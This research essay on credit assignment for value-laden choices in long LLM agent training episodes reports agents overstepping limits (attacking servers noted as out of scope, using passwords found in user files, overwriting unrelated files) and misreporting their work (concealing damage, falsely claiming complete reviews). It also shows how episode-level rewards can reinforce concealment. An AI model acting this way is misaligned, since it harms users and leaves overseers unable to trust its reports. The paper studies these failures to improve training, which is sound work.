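# Credit assignment for value-consistent decisions late in long agent episodes

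## Agent episodes, rewards and the late value-laden choice

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does. When the system takes many actions before receiving a reward, the training procedure must determine how strongly to reinforce or discourage each one. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. It long predates language models, but it has become more pressing as developers train them to work as agents, which carry out a task over many actions with little or no human help. Most research on credit assignment concerns task success, such as which search query or edit led to the right result. But an agent may also do hundreds of routine things and then face one decision that depends on its values, such as whether to admit a mistake that nobody has noticed. To train that decision, a developer needs a reward that reinforces or discourages it.

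*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, distinguishes the *agent*, which is the model and its prompting that together pick the next action, from the *harness*, which is the surrounding software that runs the agent's commands and keeps its memory. A *step* is one turn of the agent, in which the model writes some reasoning, takes one action such as editing a file, and receives an observation, which is whatever the environment returns. An *episode* is one complete run at a task, whether it ends in success, failure or a time-out. Many papers call a step a "turn" and an episode a "trajectory" or "rollout". A *value-laden choice* is a step at which the options differ in honesty, harm, consent or respect for limits, whether or not they also differ in task success.

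### How a reward changes the agent

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training problem. At step $t$, the agent has a history $h_t$, which contains the task prompt and everything the agent has written and observed so far. It produces an output $a_t$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, where the policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model and $\theta$ is its weights, which training adjusts. The episode $\tau$ receives a single reward $R(\tau)$ when it ends, often 1 if automatic tests pass and 0 if they fail. The goal of training is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$.

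The simplest way of doing so is an algorithm called REINFORCE. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives its update, which in the notation above is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, R(\tau)\right].$$

Moving the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ makes output $a_t$ more probable after history $h_t$. The update moves the weights in this direction for every step of the episode, in proportion to the reward. This is a *policy gradient*, and nearly all current methods for training agents are refinements of it. An output usually has hundreds of tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), and its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A reward attached to a step therefore affects all of the step's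 tokens, including the reasoning as well as the action, unless the developer separates them.

The raw reward is a poor multiplier. If an agent passes a task nearly every time, a pass carries little news about any particular action, and yet the formula reinforces all of them at full strength. Most methods therefore replace the reward with an *advantage*, a number for how much better an action did than expected:

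$$A(h,a) = Q(h,a) - V(h).$$

$V(h)$ is the reward the current agent can expect from history $h$, and $Q(h,a)$ is the reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ there and then carries on as usual. Suppose an agent at some point in a task passes 60% of the time overall, but 75% of the time if it reruns the test suite next. Rerunning the tests then has an advantage of $Q(h,a) - V(h) = 0.15$, and training makes it more likely. An action with a negative advantage becomes less likely. The advantages average to zero over the agent's own choices at that point.

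Neither $Q$ nor $V$ is directly observable, so the methods differ mainly in how they estimate them. One family trains a second network, a critic, to predict $V$ from the history. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without a critic. It runs the agent $G$ times on the same task and, in the form that Zhang gives, subtracts the group's average reward from each episode's own:

$$\hat{A}_i = R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(\tau_j).$$

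If five of eight episodes pass, the average reward is 0.625, so each passing episode gets an advantage of 0.375 and each failing one gets −0.625. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights. GRPO applies an episode's advantage to every token the agent wrote in it, whether or not the token was useful.

Some evidence suggests that steps are a more sensible unit than tokens for finer credit assignment. Ren and colleagues examined a critic's predictions in one training run of a search agent and found that differences between steps accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation within an episode. The predictions changed when the environment returned a response and stayed fairly level while the agent was writing. However, the episodes were short, averaging about eight steps (16,323 steps in 2,048 episodes).

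### Training on values

Tests can supply the reward for a coding task. To set rewards for conduct, developers usually start from a document, called a constitution or model specification, that states how the model should behave and sometimes why. To compare behaviour with this document, they commonly use a *judge*, a language model that reads part or all of an episode and scores it against written principles or a rubric.

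Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) describe one such pipeline in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on short constitutions with five rules. Three rules were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America. The researchers included these because the original model lacked them and any change would be easy to measure. They trained the model first on synthetic documents about the rules, then on example answers that followed them. In the last stage, the model answered questions to which one of the rules applied, a Claude model checked each answer against the constitution, and GRPO used the verdict as the reward.

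The trained models learned the preferences almost completely, nearly always picking the listed cheese and the American company. But on an evaluation of harmful actions by agents, models trained on two of the three versions of the constitution did somewhat worse than the original model, and the third did about as well. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single small model and one evaluation. Still, the judge in this pipeline scored answers to questions that the researchers had written so that a rule would apply, whereas an agent has to recognise for itself that a rule applies, possibly after hours of doing something else.

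### How long episodes are

Zhang's survey gives typical lengths for the benchmarks on which researchers train and test agents.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, WebShop | Household tasks in a text world; purchases in a simulated shop | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| WebArena | Tasks on realistic websites | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench | Repairs to real software projects | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
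| OSWorld | Work on a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on the shorter episodes near the top of this table, and Zhang gives the range for current credit-assignment methods as 5 to 30 turns. Some newer work does not go further. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which appeared after the survey's cut-off, reports results on ALFWorld and WebShop, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. "Long-horizon" can therefore refer to episodes of a dozen steps. By contrast, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ordinary session with a coding agent may span hundreds of iterations.

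### A file overwritten at step 40

Agents have crossed limits that they had noted in their own reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues describe one case from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted that the attack was out of scope. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. METR took the cases from its own evaluations, company reports and other documents, and chose them partly because they were interesting, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen.

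A more ordinary case is easier to analyse. A coding agent works on a task for 300 steps of about 500 tokens each, or 150,000 tokens in all. At step 40 it overwrites a file that belongs to the user and has nothing to do with the task. At step 260 it notices what it did, and it can either tell the user or carry on and say nothing. The tests that grade the task do not involve the file, so the agent's choice does not affect whether they pass. This situation arises in one training episode in ten.

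The case is invented, but its elements are fairly common. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and analysed the consequences of the 207 that involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting or corrupting files was the most frequent operation, at 44%, and 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project directory. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68% of reports, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and lied about what had happened in 11%. These figures don't measure how often agents are honest, because people rarely report an agent that promptly admits a small mistake. In much of the 68%, the agent probably never noticed the damage, which is a failure of care or attention but doesn't involve the choice at step 260.

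A task can also succeed while the agent's account of it is false, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) shows for the reports that coding agents deliver with finished work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) measured a similar problem in review tasks. Agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. For every model, most of the incomplete runs (59% to 96%) were misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

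If the tests supply the only reward in the example, then $Q$ is the same for disclosure and for silence, both advantages are zero, and training favours neither. In real cases, disclosure may use up steps or lead the user to stop the work, so silence would have the higher expected test reward. Training the agent to act on the value therefore requires a further reward, such as a judge's score, but a score for the whole episode would apply equally to all 300 steps.

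An *exposure* is a training episode in which the value-laden choice arises. This happens in about one episode in ten, so 1,000 episodes contain about 100 exposures. If the agent initially discloses in one exposure out of twenty, those 1,000 episodes yield five disclosures, which make up about 2,500 of 150 million tokens. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the agent already does at least occasionally, so anything the agent learns about disclosure from these episodes has to come from those five steps and their contrast with the other 95.

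### Late choices, early causes and drift

Much of the literature on long episodes deals with a different problem, in which early choices have late consequences. *TrajEvolve* (2026), which proposes a training method for such cases, notes that an action's effect may not show until many steps later. Zhang gives the example of an agent that stores information it needs twenty turns later. The overwriting at step 40 is also an early choice of this kind. Its harm becomes apparent 220 steps later, and to discourage it, a training method must link the harm to the choice across all the steps in between.

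The disclosure at step 260 avoids that problem because everything that makes it right is already in the history when the agent acts. A competent reader of that history could approve of it without knowing how the episode ends. But the choice is hard to reach in training, since it arises only after a particular mistake and a particular discovery, and it is one step among 300. The two training goals also interfere slightly. As an agent learns not to overwrite files at step 40, it has fewer mistakes to disclose at step 260 and so gets less practice disclosing them.

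Gradual drift may have no single decisive step. Chen and colleagues use "coherence" to mean that an agent's actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal, rather than silently drifting or forgetting earlier commitments. An agent might edit one file just outside its task at step 60, a few more at step 120, and by step 260 treat the user's whole home directory as its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), an account of the company's internal use of a long-running model, describes sequences in which each step can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome. In such sequences there is little for a single-step reward to penalize, so assigning credit to a longer stretch or the whole episode seems the more natural remedy.

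Drift and late choices can occur together. By step 260, the user's original instructions are about 130,000 tokens back. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, but the company published no figures. An agent that does not mention the file may be concealing its mistake, or it may have forgotten an instruction to report changes outside the task. If the reasoning is terse, the two cases look identical in the transcript, and a penalty at step 260 would apply equally to both.

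## Two meanings of credit: contribution to the result and judgement of the act

A step can deserve credit because it helped to bring about the result, or because it was the right thing to do. Research on credit assignment nearly always concerns the first kind of credit. But in the example of the overwritten file, telling the user at step 260 does not help the tests pass, so a developer who wants to reinforce that step has to start by judging the act itself.

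### Contribution to the result

An action's *contribution* is the expected difference in final reward between that action and a reference action from the same state. In the notation of Zhang's survey, slightly rearranged, it is

$$\Delta_u = \mathbb{E}_\rho[R \mid z_u, a] - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim q_u}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[R \mid z_u, a']\,\big].$$

Here $u$ is the unit that receives the credit, such as one step. The agent took action $a$ there, and $a'$ is a reference action drawn from a distribution $q_u$ that the researcher must declare. The first term is the expected final reward $R$ if the agent takes $a$, and the second is the expected final reward if it takes $a'$ instead. Both cases start from the same state $z_u$, which includes files, running processes and anything else that affects what happens next, whether or not the agent can see it. $\rho$ covers everything after the choice: which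 policy continues, for how long, how the grader works and how the comparison treats randomness.

An action's contribution depends on the reference action it is compared with. Take the earlier agent, which passes 75% of the time if it reruns the tests next and 60% of the time overall. Suppose its only alternative is to submit at once, which passes 50% of the time. Rerunning the tests contributes 0.15 compared with the agent's usual mix of choices, and 0.25 compared with submitting at once. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the reference action comes from the agent's own policy and the same policy continues both episodes, the expected difference is exactly the advantage. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, similarly describes credit as what an action contributed beyond what the history had already determined.

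Luck accounts for much of the difficulty in measuring an action's contribution. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes part of the problem as working out how far external, uncontrollable factors caused an outcome. A search agent may issue a good query and then phrase its answer badly, or issue a poor one and guess right. If a query raises the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.55, its contribution is 0.10, but any single episode ends with a reward of 0 or 1, so the contribution can only be estimated by averaging over many comparisons.

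### Why the test result can't teach disclosure

Disclosure and silence do equally well on the tests, so each contributes zero to that reward, whichever action is the reference. But suppose the agent passes 70% of the time after silence and only 63% of the time after disclosure, because the user sometimes stops the work. Disclosure then contributes −0.07 relative to silence, and estimating this more accurately makes the problem worse because it discourages disclosure more reliably.

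Some methods spread an episode's final reward over its steps, so part of it could go to the disclosure. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that such redistribution does not change which policies are best. Their method trains a network to predict an episode's total reward and credits each step with the change in the prediction. The step rewards still add up to the original reward, so every policy earns what it earned before. An episode that passes with disclosure and one that passes with silence both total 1, however the method divides the reward. A bonus of 0.2 at step 260 would have to come out of other steps in the same episode.

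In the ideal redistribution, each step receives the change it causes in the expected final reward. Neither disclosure nor silence changes that expectation, so both receive zero. If training used only each step's own share, an inaccurate redistribution could still favour one over the other, but this would be an error in the method and could as easily favour silence as disclosure.

A verdict on disclosure therefore has to enter the reward before any method can assign it to a step. Suppose a judge gives 1 for disclosure and 0 for silence, and the developer adds $\lambda$ times this verdict to the test reward. An agent that discloses in one exposure out of twenty has an expected verdict of 0.05. If the choice doesn't affect the tests, disclosure has an advantage of $0.95\lambda$ and silence $-0.05\lambda$. If disclosure lowers the pass rate by 0.07, $\lambda$ must exceed 0.07 for training to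 favour it. Redistribution becomes useful only once the reward includes this verdict, which it can then move to step 260.

### Judgement of the act

A *judgement* is an assessment of an act based on what the agent knew when it acted. It can be a score $J(h_t, a_t)$, which depends on the history and the action but not on how the episode turns out.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* offers a formal precedent. It defines a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that person's action. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. Blame is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations he or she thought possible.

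An agent's responsibility for an outcome can differ from its blame. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, yet each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient may also be fully responsible for the death but not to blame, if he did not know that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern add that what the doctor should have known may matter more than what he did know.

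Blame in this sense still depends on causing an outcome, and the definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions. A judge of honesty has to consider more than outcomes, since a lie can be wrong even if it has no consequences.

### Four cases

In 409 of the 1,140 file-review runs in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, agents explicitly claimed a complete review that they had not done. In another 213, they did not mention that the review was incomplete. Models differed in which they did. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in the rest, whereas Grok-4.6 made false claims in 8 of its 82 and left the gap unmentioned in 54. These labels are based on comparing the agent's account with its own record of file reads, and do not measure the quality of the review.

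Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file. The skipped reading probably caused the misses, since the claim came afterwards. A reward for finding defects would therefore discourage skipping files but do little to discourage the false claim. The harm from an omission can also surface too late for grading. In 10% of the file-damage reports where Zhong and colleagues knew when the user noticed the damage, the user noticed it only later.

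A harmful act can raise task success. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a task that an agent completes by breaking the rules, for instance by bypassing authorization or making up a confirmation. The researchers tested three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers under written policies, and had GPT-5 judge the full transcripts. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved violations. When the researchers disqualified those, no model passed more than 24% of tasks in all four attempts. These figures are rough, because GPT-5 was also one of the models tested and the researchers found contradictory reward signals in the benchmark. The violations also may not have caused the successes.

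When a violation causes the success, contribution and judgement have opposite signs. Suppose an agent passes 60% of the time if it asks the user for access, and 90% of the time if it uses a password found in the user's files. Using the password contributes 0.30 relative to asking, so training still favours it if the penalty is smaller than 0.30. Cao and colleagues disqualify corrupt successes outright. If a developer turned that rule into a reward, using the password would have an expected reward of 0, compared with 0.60 for asking.

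A reckless act can happen to do no harm. Suppose an agent deletes every file in the user's home directory whose name fits a certain pattern, without checking which files those are, and no files match. A judge should mark this down. A reward that counted lost files would also penalise the command on average across many users, because it would sometimes destroy something. But in this user's directory, the command will destroy nothing however often a researcher restores the directory and runs it again. Restoring the exact state makes the comparison accurate, but it also holds fixed the absence of matching files, which the agent didn't know about. To capture the recklessness, the average has to run over the directories the agent might have been facing, as in Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame.

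Philosophers discuss good-faith acts that turn out badly as cases of moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines this as correctly judging someone even though a significant part of what we assess was beyond that person's control. An earlier version of the entry describes two careful drivers, one of whom kills a dog that runs into the road. We are reluctant to blame that driver more than the other, though the entry adds that many everyday judgements do seem to depend on luck. Similarly, an agent might follow a project's documented procedure for restoring a backup and lose data because the documentation was out of date. A reward based on the outcome would discourage following the procedure, while a judgement of the act would not.

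Zhang divides actions that look bad in hindsight into three useful categories. In a *decision error*, the agent had enough information and chose poorly. In an *information gap*, the agent lacked critical information that no available action could have supplied. An *exploratory action* was a sensible attempt to find something out, even if the immediate result was bad. Zhang notes that most current methods don't draw these distinctions and assign credit by outcomes.

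Overwriting the user's file at step 40 could be a decision error or the result of an information gap. The agent made a decision error if a directory listing at step 12 had shown whose file it was, or if a quick check would have shown this and the agent didn't make one. If nothing could have shown it, there was an information gap, and punishing the agent would teach it little about care. An agent that spent five steps checking who owned the file and found nothing useful was exploring, and a developer would probably want to keep that habit. Silence at step 260 is harder to classify, because the agent has all the information it needs but its silence is an error only by a standard that includes honesty.

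### What a comparison needs and what a log can hide

Zhang gives two results on when contribution can be measured. The positive one is that restoring the state before the choice allows an unbiased comparison. A researcher saves the full state, continues the episode with the agent's action, then restores the state and continues with a reference action. Both actions must be possible in that state and mean the same thing in both runs. The runs must also have the same policy, time limit, grader and treatment of randomness. The average difference in reward over many such pairs is then an unbiased estimate of $\Delta_u$. Using the same random numbers in both runs can make the estimate less noisy without changing the quantity being estimated.

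To restore the state at step 260, the researcher would need the disk as it was, with the file already overwritten, and any running processes, as well as the old transcript. Even then, the comparison measures only what the reward contains. If the reward is the test result, the comparison gives an unbiased estimate of zero. The practical evidence also comes from much shorter episodes. Surio and colleagues used comparisons of this kind to train agents on question-answering tasks that allowed at most four searches.

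Zhang proves that a text log can leave even the sign of an action's contribution undetermined. The proof uses a small abstract example, illustrated here with an agent that looks after a server and can either restart it or leave it alone. The server has hung half the time and is healthy the other half. The agent can see which from a screenshot, but the text log omits the screenshot. The agent restarts the server whenever it has hung and otherwise leaves it alone, and every episode succeeds. The log therefore shows the same history each time, followed by one of the two actions and a reward of 1.

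Two worlds could produce this log. In world A, a hung server needs a restart, and a healthy one keeps working whatever the agent does. In world B, a hung server recovers without a restart, but restarting a healthy one ruins a running job.

| | Server hung: reward if restarted / left alone | Server healthy: reward if restarted / left alone | Average contribution of restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = +½ |
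| World B | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | ½(1 − 1) + ½(0 − 1) = −½ |

The two worlds differ only in what would have happened if the agent had taken the other action. The log doesn't record this, so collecting more logs would not help. Restoring the server to its hung state and leaving it alone would show which world is the real one, because the episode would fail in world A and succeed in world B.

A researcher can still learn an action's contribution from logs alone if they contain everything relevant to both the choice and the outcome, and if the agent sometimes took each action in the same circumstances. But agents often act on things that a transcript leaves out, such as the state of a database or a web page. A language model's estimate of contribution from a transcript is therefore a prediction, and Zhang recommends checking it against actual reruns.

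Judging an act depends less on what would have happened otherwise than measuring its contribution does. To decide whether an agent lied about a file, a judge needs to know what the agent did and what it said. Gaps in the record still matter. For example, a judge can't tell a justified restart from a careless one without the screenshot.

### Is a verdict just another reward?

One could object that values are not a special case, because once the verdict is part of the reward, the contrast formula applies to it as it does to any other number. Zhang makes the related point that some existing methods blur the line between assigning credit and designing rewards by replacing the final reward with scores for progress or information gained. Zhang argues that credit assignment is best seen as part of reward engineering.

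As mathematics, the objection is right. A policy gradient has no separate channel for honesty, and a model can't tell from an advantage of 0.3 whether it came from a passed test or a judge's approval. What differs is where the evidence lies. Whether a search query at step 10 helped depends on what happened after step 10 and on what would have happened with another query. Whether a statement at step 260 is true depends on what the agent did before it. If a verdict depends only on the history and the action, and doesn't alter later verdicts, its share of the contribution is

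$$\lambda\left(J(h_u,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim q_u}\left[J(h_u,a')\right]\right).$$

Judging the act doesn't require running the rest of the episode, and luck after the choice can't affect the judgement. This is a considerable advantage when 40 more steps remain, and it grows with the number of remaining steps.

Within the record, Cao and colleagues compare the written policy with the agent's actions, the policy with what the agent said about it, tool results with the data the agent reported, and the agent's claims about its actions with the actions themselves. For the overwritten file, the relevant evidence is the write at step 40 and the agent's later account of its work. Comparing them is laborious because they are more than 200 steps apart, but both are in the record.

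The difference is one of degree. Some questions of competence also have their evidence close at hand, since a reader can often check a line of a mathematical proof from the lines before it. Judging harm, however, often requires forecasting consequences. A reader can judge a false statement as soon as the agent makes it, but may have to wait until the agent's last chance to speak before judging silence. An agent that says nothing at step 260 may still report the overwritten file in its final message at step 300.

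## One score at the end of the episode

The simplest way to train an agent's conduct is to include it in the score the episode already receives. A judge reads the finished episode, the developer subtracts a penalty from the test score if the agent behaved badly, and the training algorithm uses the total as the reward. Suppose the agent in the earlier example scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, minus 0.2 if it noticed the overwritten file and didn't mention it. Suppose also that the tests pass half the time, whatever the agent does about the file.

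GRPO might run this agent eight times on one task, with these results:

| Episodes | Tests | Overwritten file | Score | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pass | Never came up | 1 | +0.525 |
| 1 | Pass | Concealed | 0.8 | +0.325 |
| 3 | Fail | Never came up | 0 | −0.475 |
| 1 | Fail | Disclosed | 0 | −0.475 |

The average score is 0.475, so in this group training reinforces concealment and discourages disclosure. It also reinforces everything else in the concealing episode to the same degree, including the overwriting at step 40. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of GRPO that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This changes +0.325 to +0.68 and −0.475 to −0.99, but every token in an episode still gets the same number.

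Such reversals are fairly common. In a quarter of pairs where one episode conceals and the other discloses, the concealing episode scores higher because it passes and the other fails. In the remaining pairs the disclosing episode scores higher, so training favours disclosure on average. How many episodes the averaging takes depends on four separate obstacles: delay, noise, rarity and dilution.

### Delay

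Many reinforcement learning algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor for every step between the action and the reward. With a factor of 0.99, a reward at step 300 has a weight of $0.99^{40} = 67\%$ at step 260, but only $0.99^{260} = 7\%$ at step 40, where the overwriting happens, and $0.99^{299} = 5\%$ at step 1. Discounting therefore reduces the reward much less for the late choice than for an early one.

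Developers can avoid this loss by setting the discount factor to 1. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the return from any intermediate step then equals the final reward. GRPO with a single episode-end score has the same property, so delay alone does not reduce the credit a step receives.

Delay can return through a second parameter in algorithms that use a critic. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the most common of these, usually computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation. Without a discount, the formula is

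$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is any reward at step $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the critic's prediction error at that step. If the critic has learned that concealment lowers the score by 0.2, its prediction drops immediately after step 260 and the choice gets the full penalty. Otherwise the penalty first appears as an error at step 300, and only $\lambda^{40}$ of it reaches step 260. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, give 0.95 as the usual value of $\lambda$.

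| Setting | Weight at step 260 | Weight at step 40 | Weight at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 1, $\lambda = 1$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Discount 0.99 per step, $\lambda = 1$ | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Discount 1, $\lambda = 0.95$ per step | 13% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Discount 1, $\lambda = 0.95$ per token | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

The last row matters because training code for language models often counts $l$ in tokens. The 40 steps after the choice contain about 20,000 tokens, and $0.95^l$ falls below 1% after 90 tokens. A choice at step 260 then gets about as little credit from the final score as one at step 1, unless the critic's estimates can supply the missing credit.

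Yuan and colleagues recommend $\lambda = 1$ for training the critic and 0.95 for training the policy. They also pretrained the critic, and the two changes together raised PPO's score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025) also separates the two settings and recommends $\lambda = 1$ for the critic. Both papers study single long answers, with no tool calls or changing environment, but the decay is calculated the same way for agents.

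### Noise

The test result makes the score vary far more than the conduct penalty does. A score that is 1 or 0 with equal probability has a variance of 0.25. If $n$ exposures end in disclosure and $n$ in concealment, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n} + \frac{0.25}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}.$$

The true difference is 0.2. For it to equal two standard errors, $n$ must be $0.5/0.1^2 = 50$. This means 100 exposures, which take about 1,000 episodes because the situation arises in one episode in ten. At two standard errors, the measured difference has the right sign about 98% of the time.

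The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent, that the judge makes no errors, that the choice doesn't affect the tests, and that the agent chooses each option equally often. The last assumption is optimistic, because the earlier agent disclosed in only one exposure out of twenty. With that imbalance, the same precision takes about 530 exposures, or 5,300 episodes. If the options are balanced but the judge gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, the difference shrinks to 0.16 and each option needs about 80 exposures.

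A bigger penalty quickly reduces the number of exposures needed. For a penalty of $c$, the formula gives $n = 2/c^2$ exposures of each option, so a penalty of 0.4 needs about 13. But a bigger penalty also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes and makes the agent more likely to avoid situations where it might incur the penalty.

The number of steps remaining also matters. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) separates the difficulty of sampling a useful action from the difficulty of estimating its advantage accurately. It finds that the second grows exponentially with the number of steps remaining, so a choice's advantage is easier to estimate with 40 steps to go than with 299. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) similarly reports that the variance of the final return can grow exponentially with episode length. A fixed score range limits this growth. For a score between −0.2 and 1, the variance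 can't exceed 0.36 at any episode length.

GRPO loses part of the benefit of a choice coming late in the episode. As *From Outcomes to Actions* points out, it uses the same baseline for every step, an estimate of the expected score at the start. The choice at step 260 therefore also gets credit or blame for luck in the first 259 steps. Suppose that by step 260 the work is equally likely to be going well, with a 90% chance of passing, or badly, with a 10% chance. A baseline that reflected this would leave a variance of 0.09 instead of 0.25, and 18 exposures of each option would be enough.

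### Rarity

Noise is a problem only when both options have occurred often enough to compare, and in many groups neither has. If each episode has a 10% chance of an exposure, a group of eight contains none 43% of the time ($0.9^8$).

For a direct comparison on the same task, one episode must disclose and another must conceal. If the agent is equally likely to do either once the choice arises, each option has a 5% chance per episode, and the probability that both appear in the group is

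$$1 - 2(0.95)^8 + (0.9)^8 = 10.4\%.$$

If the agent conceals only 5% of the time, concealment has a chance of 0.5% per episode and disclosure 9.5%, and the probability falls to

$$1 - (0.995)^8 - (0.905)^8 + (0.9)^8 = 2.0\%.$$

The result is the same if disclosure is the rare option. Learning is therefore slow both at the start, when the agent hardly ever discloses, and later, when it still occasionally conceals.

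Larger groups help somewhat. With 5% concealment, there is a 14% chance that one group of 32 contains both options, compared with an 8% chance that at least one of four groups of eight does. Finding the tasks that produce the situation helps more. If a tenth of the tasks always led to it and the others never did, a group of eight on one of those tasks would have a 34% chance of containing both options at the same concealment rate.

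Groups in which every episode gets the same score have no effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these silent groups and gives their probability for a pass-or-fail reward as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance of passing and $G$ is the group size. With eight episodes, the probability is under 1% when $p = 0.5$ and 66% on an easy task with $p = 0.95$. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every episode passes or every episode fails, and samples more to replace them.

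Groups whose episodes all get the same test result are useful for training conduct, because the tests add no noise to the comparison. If all eight episodes in a group pass and one of the eight conceals something, the scores differ only because of the concealment. When GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the concealing episode gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, the same as if it had failed the tests. Filtering groups by test results alone would discard these groups, so the filter should use the full score.

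Meanwhile, most groups update the model without containing the behaviour the developer wants. Plyusov and colleagues derive the probability that a group of $N$ mixes successes and failures but misses a rare kind of success:

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall chance of success and $\tau$ is the chance of a success of the rare kind. For passing episodes that include a disclosure, $\tau = 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$, and with $\mu = 0.5$ and $N = 8$ the probability is 97%. In a simplified model of training, Plyusov and colleagues show that correct answers missing from the sample can become less likely even as correct answers overall become more likely. They countered this by giving less weight to groups in which most attempts succeed. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and groups of eight, the change raised the share of mathematics problems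 solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%.

The parallel with disclosure is loose. A model starts choosing between two solutions to a mathematics problem at the first token, but it chooses between disclosure and concealment only once the file has come up. Training on episodes where the file never comes up can only indirectly affect whether the model discloses, through shared weights.

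### Dilution

Even a perfectly reliable score would apply to the wrong tokens as well as the right ones. Suppose the agent expresses its choice at step 260 in 200 tokens, including the relevant reasoning and either a message to the user or the next command. Those are one in 750 of the episode's 150,000 tokens, and the other 149,800 get the same advantage.

The debugging steps' share of the update is mostly random. Competent debugging occurs in both disclosing and concealing episodes, so training sometimes reinforces it and sometimes discourages it because of the file. These effects cancel over many episodes, but until then they add noise. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the variance of this kind of update grows about linearly with the number of steps. At that rate, a 300-step episode has about 30 times the variance of a 10-step one, and a developer would need about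 30 times as many episodes for equal precision.

Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. If variance grows in proportion to the number of turns, the noise is 100 times larger measured as variance but only ten times larger measured as standard deviation. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how steps relate to each other, so it is only a rough guide.

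Dilution can also weaken the update to the tokens where the model makes the choice. If the training code averages the update over each episode's tokens, a token in a 150,000-token episode gets a hundredth of the weight of one in a 1,500-token episode. Summing over tokens avoids this but lets long episodes dominate the update. Giving each shorter segment its own reward would group the choice with fewer unrelated tokens.

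### Learning not to notice

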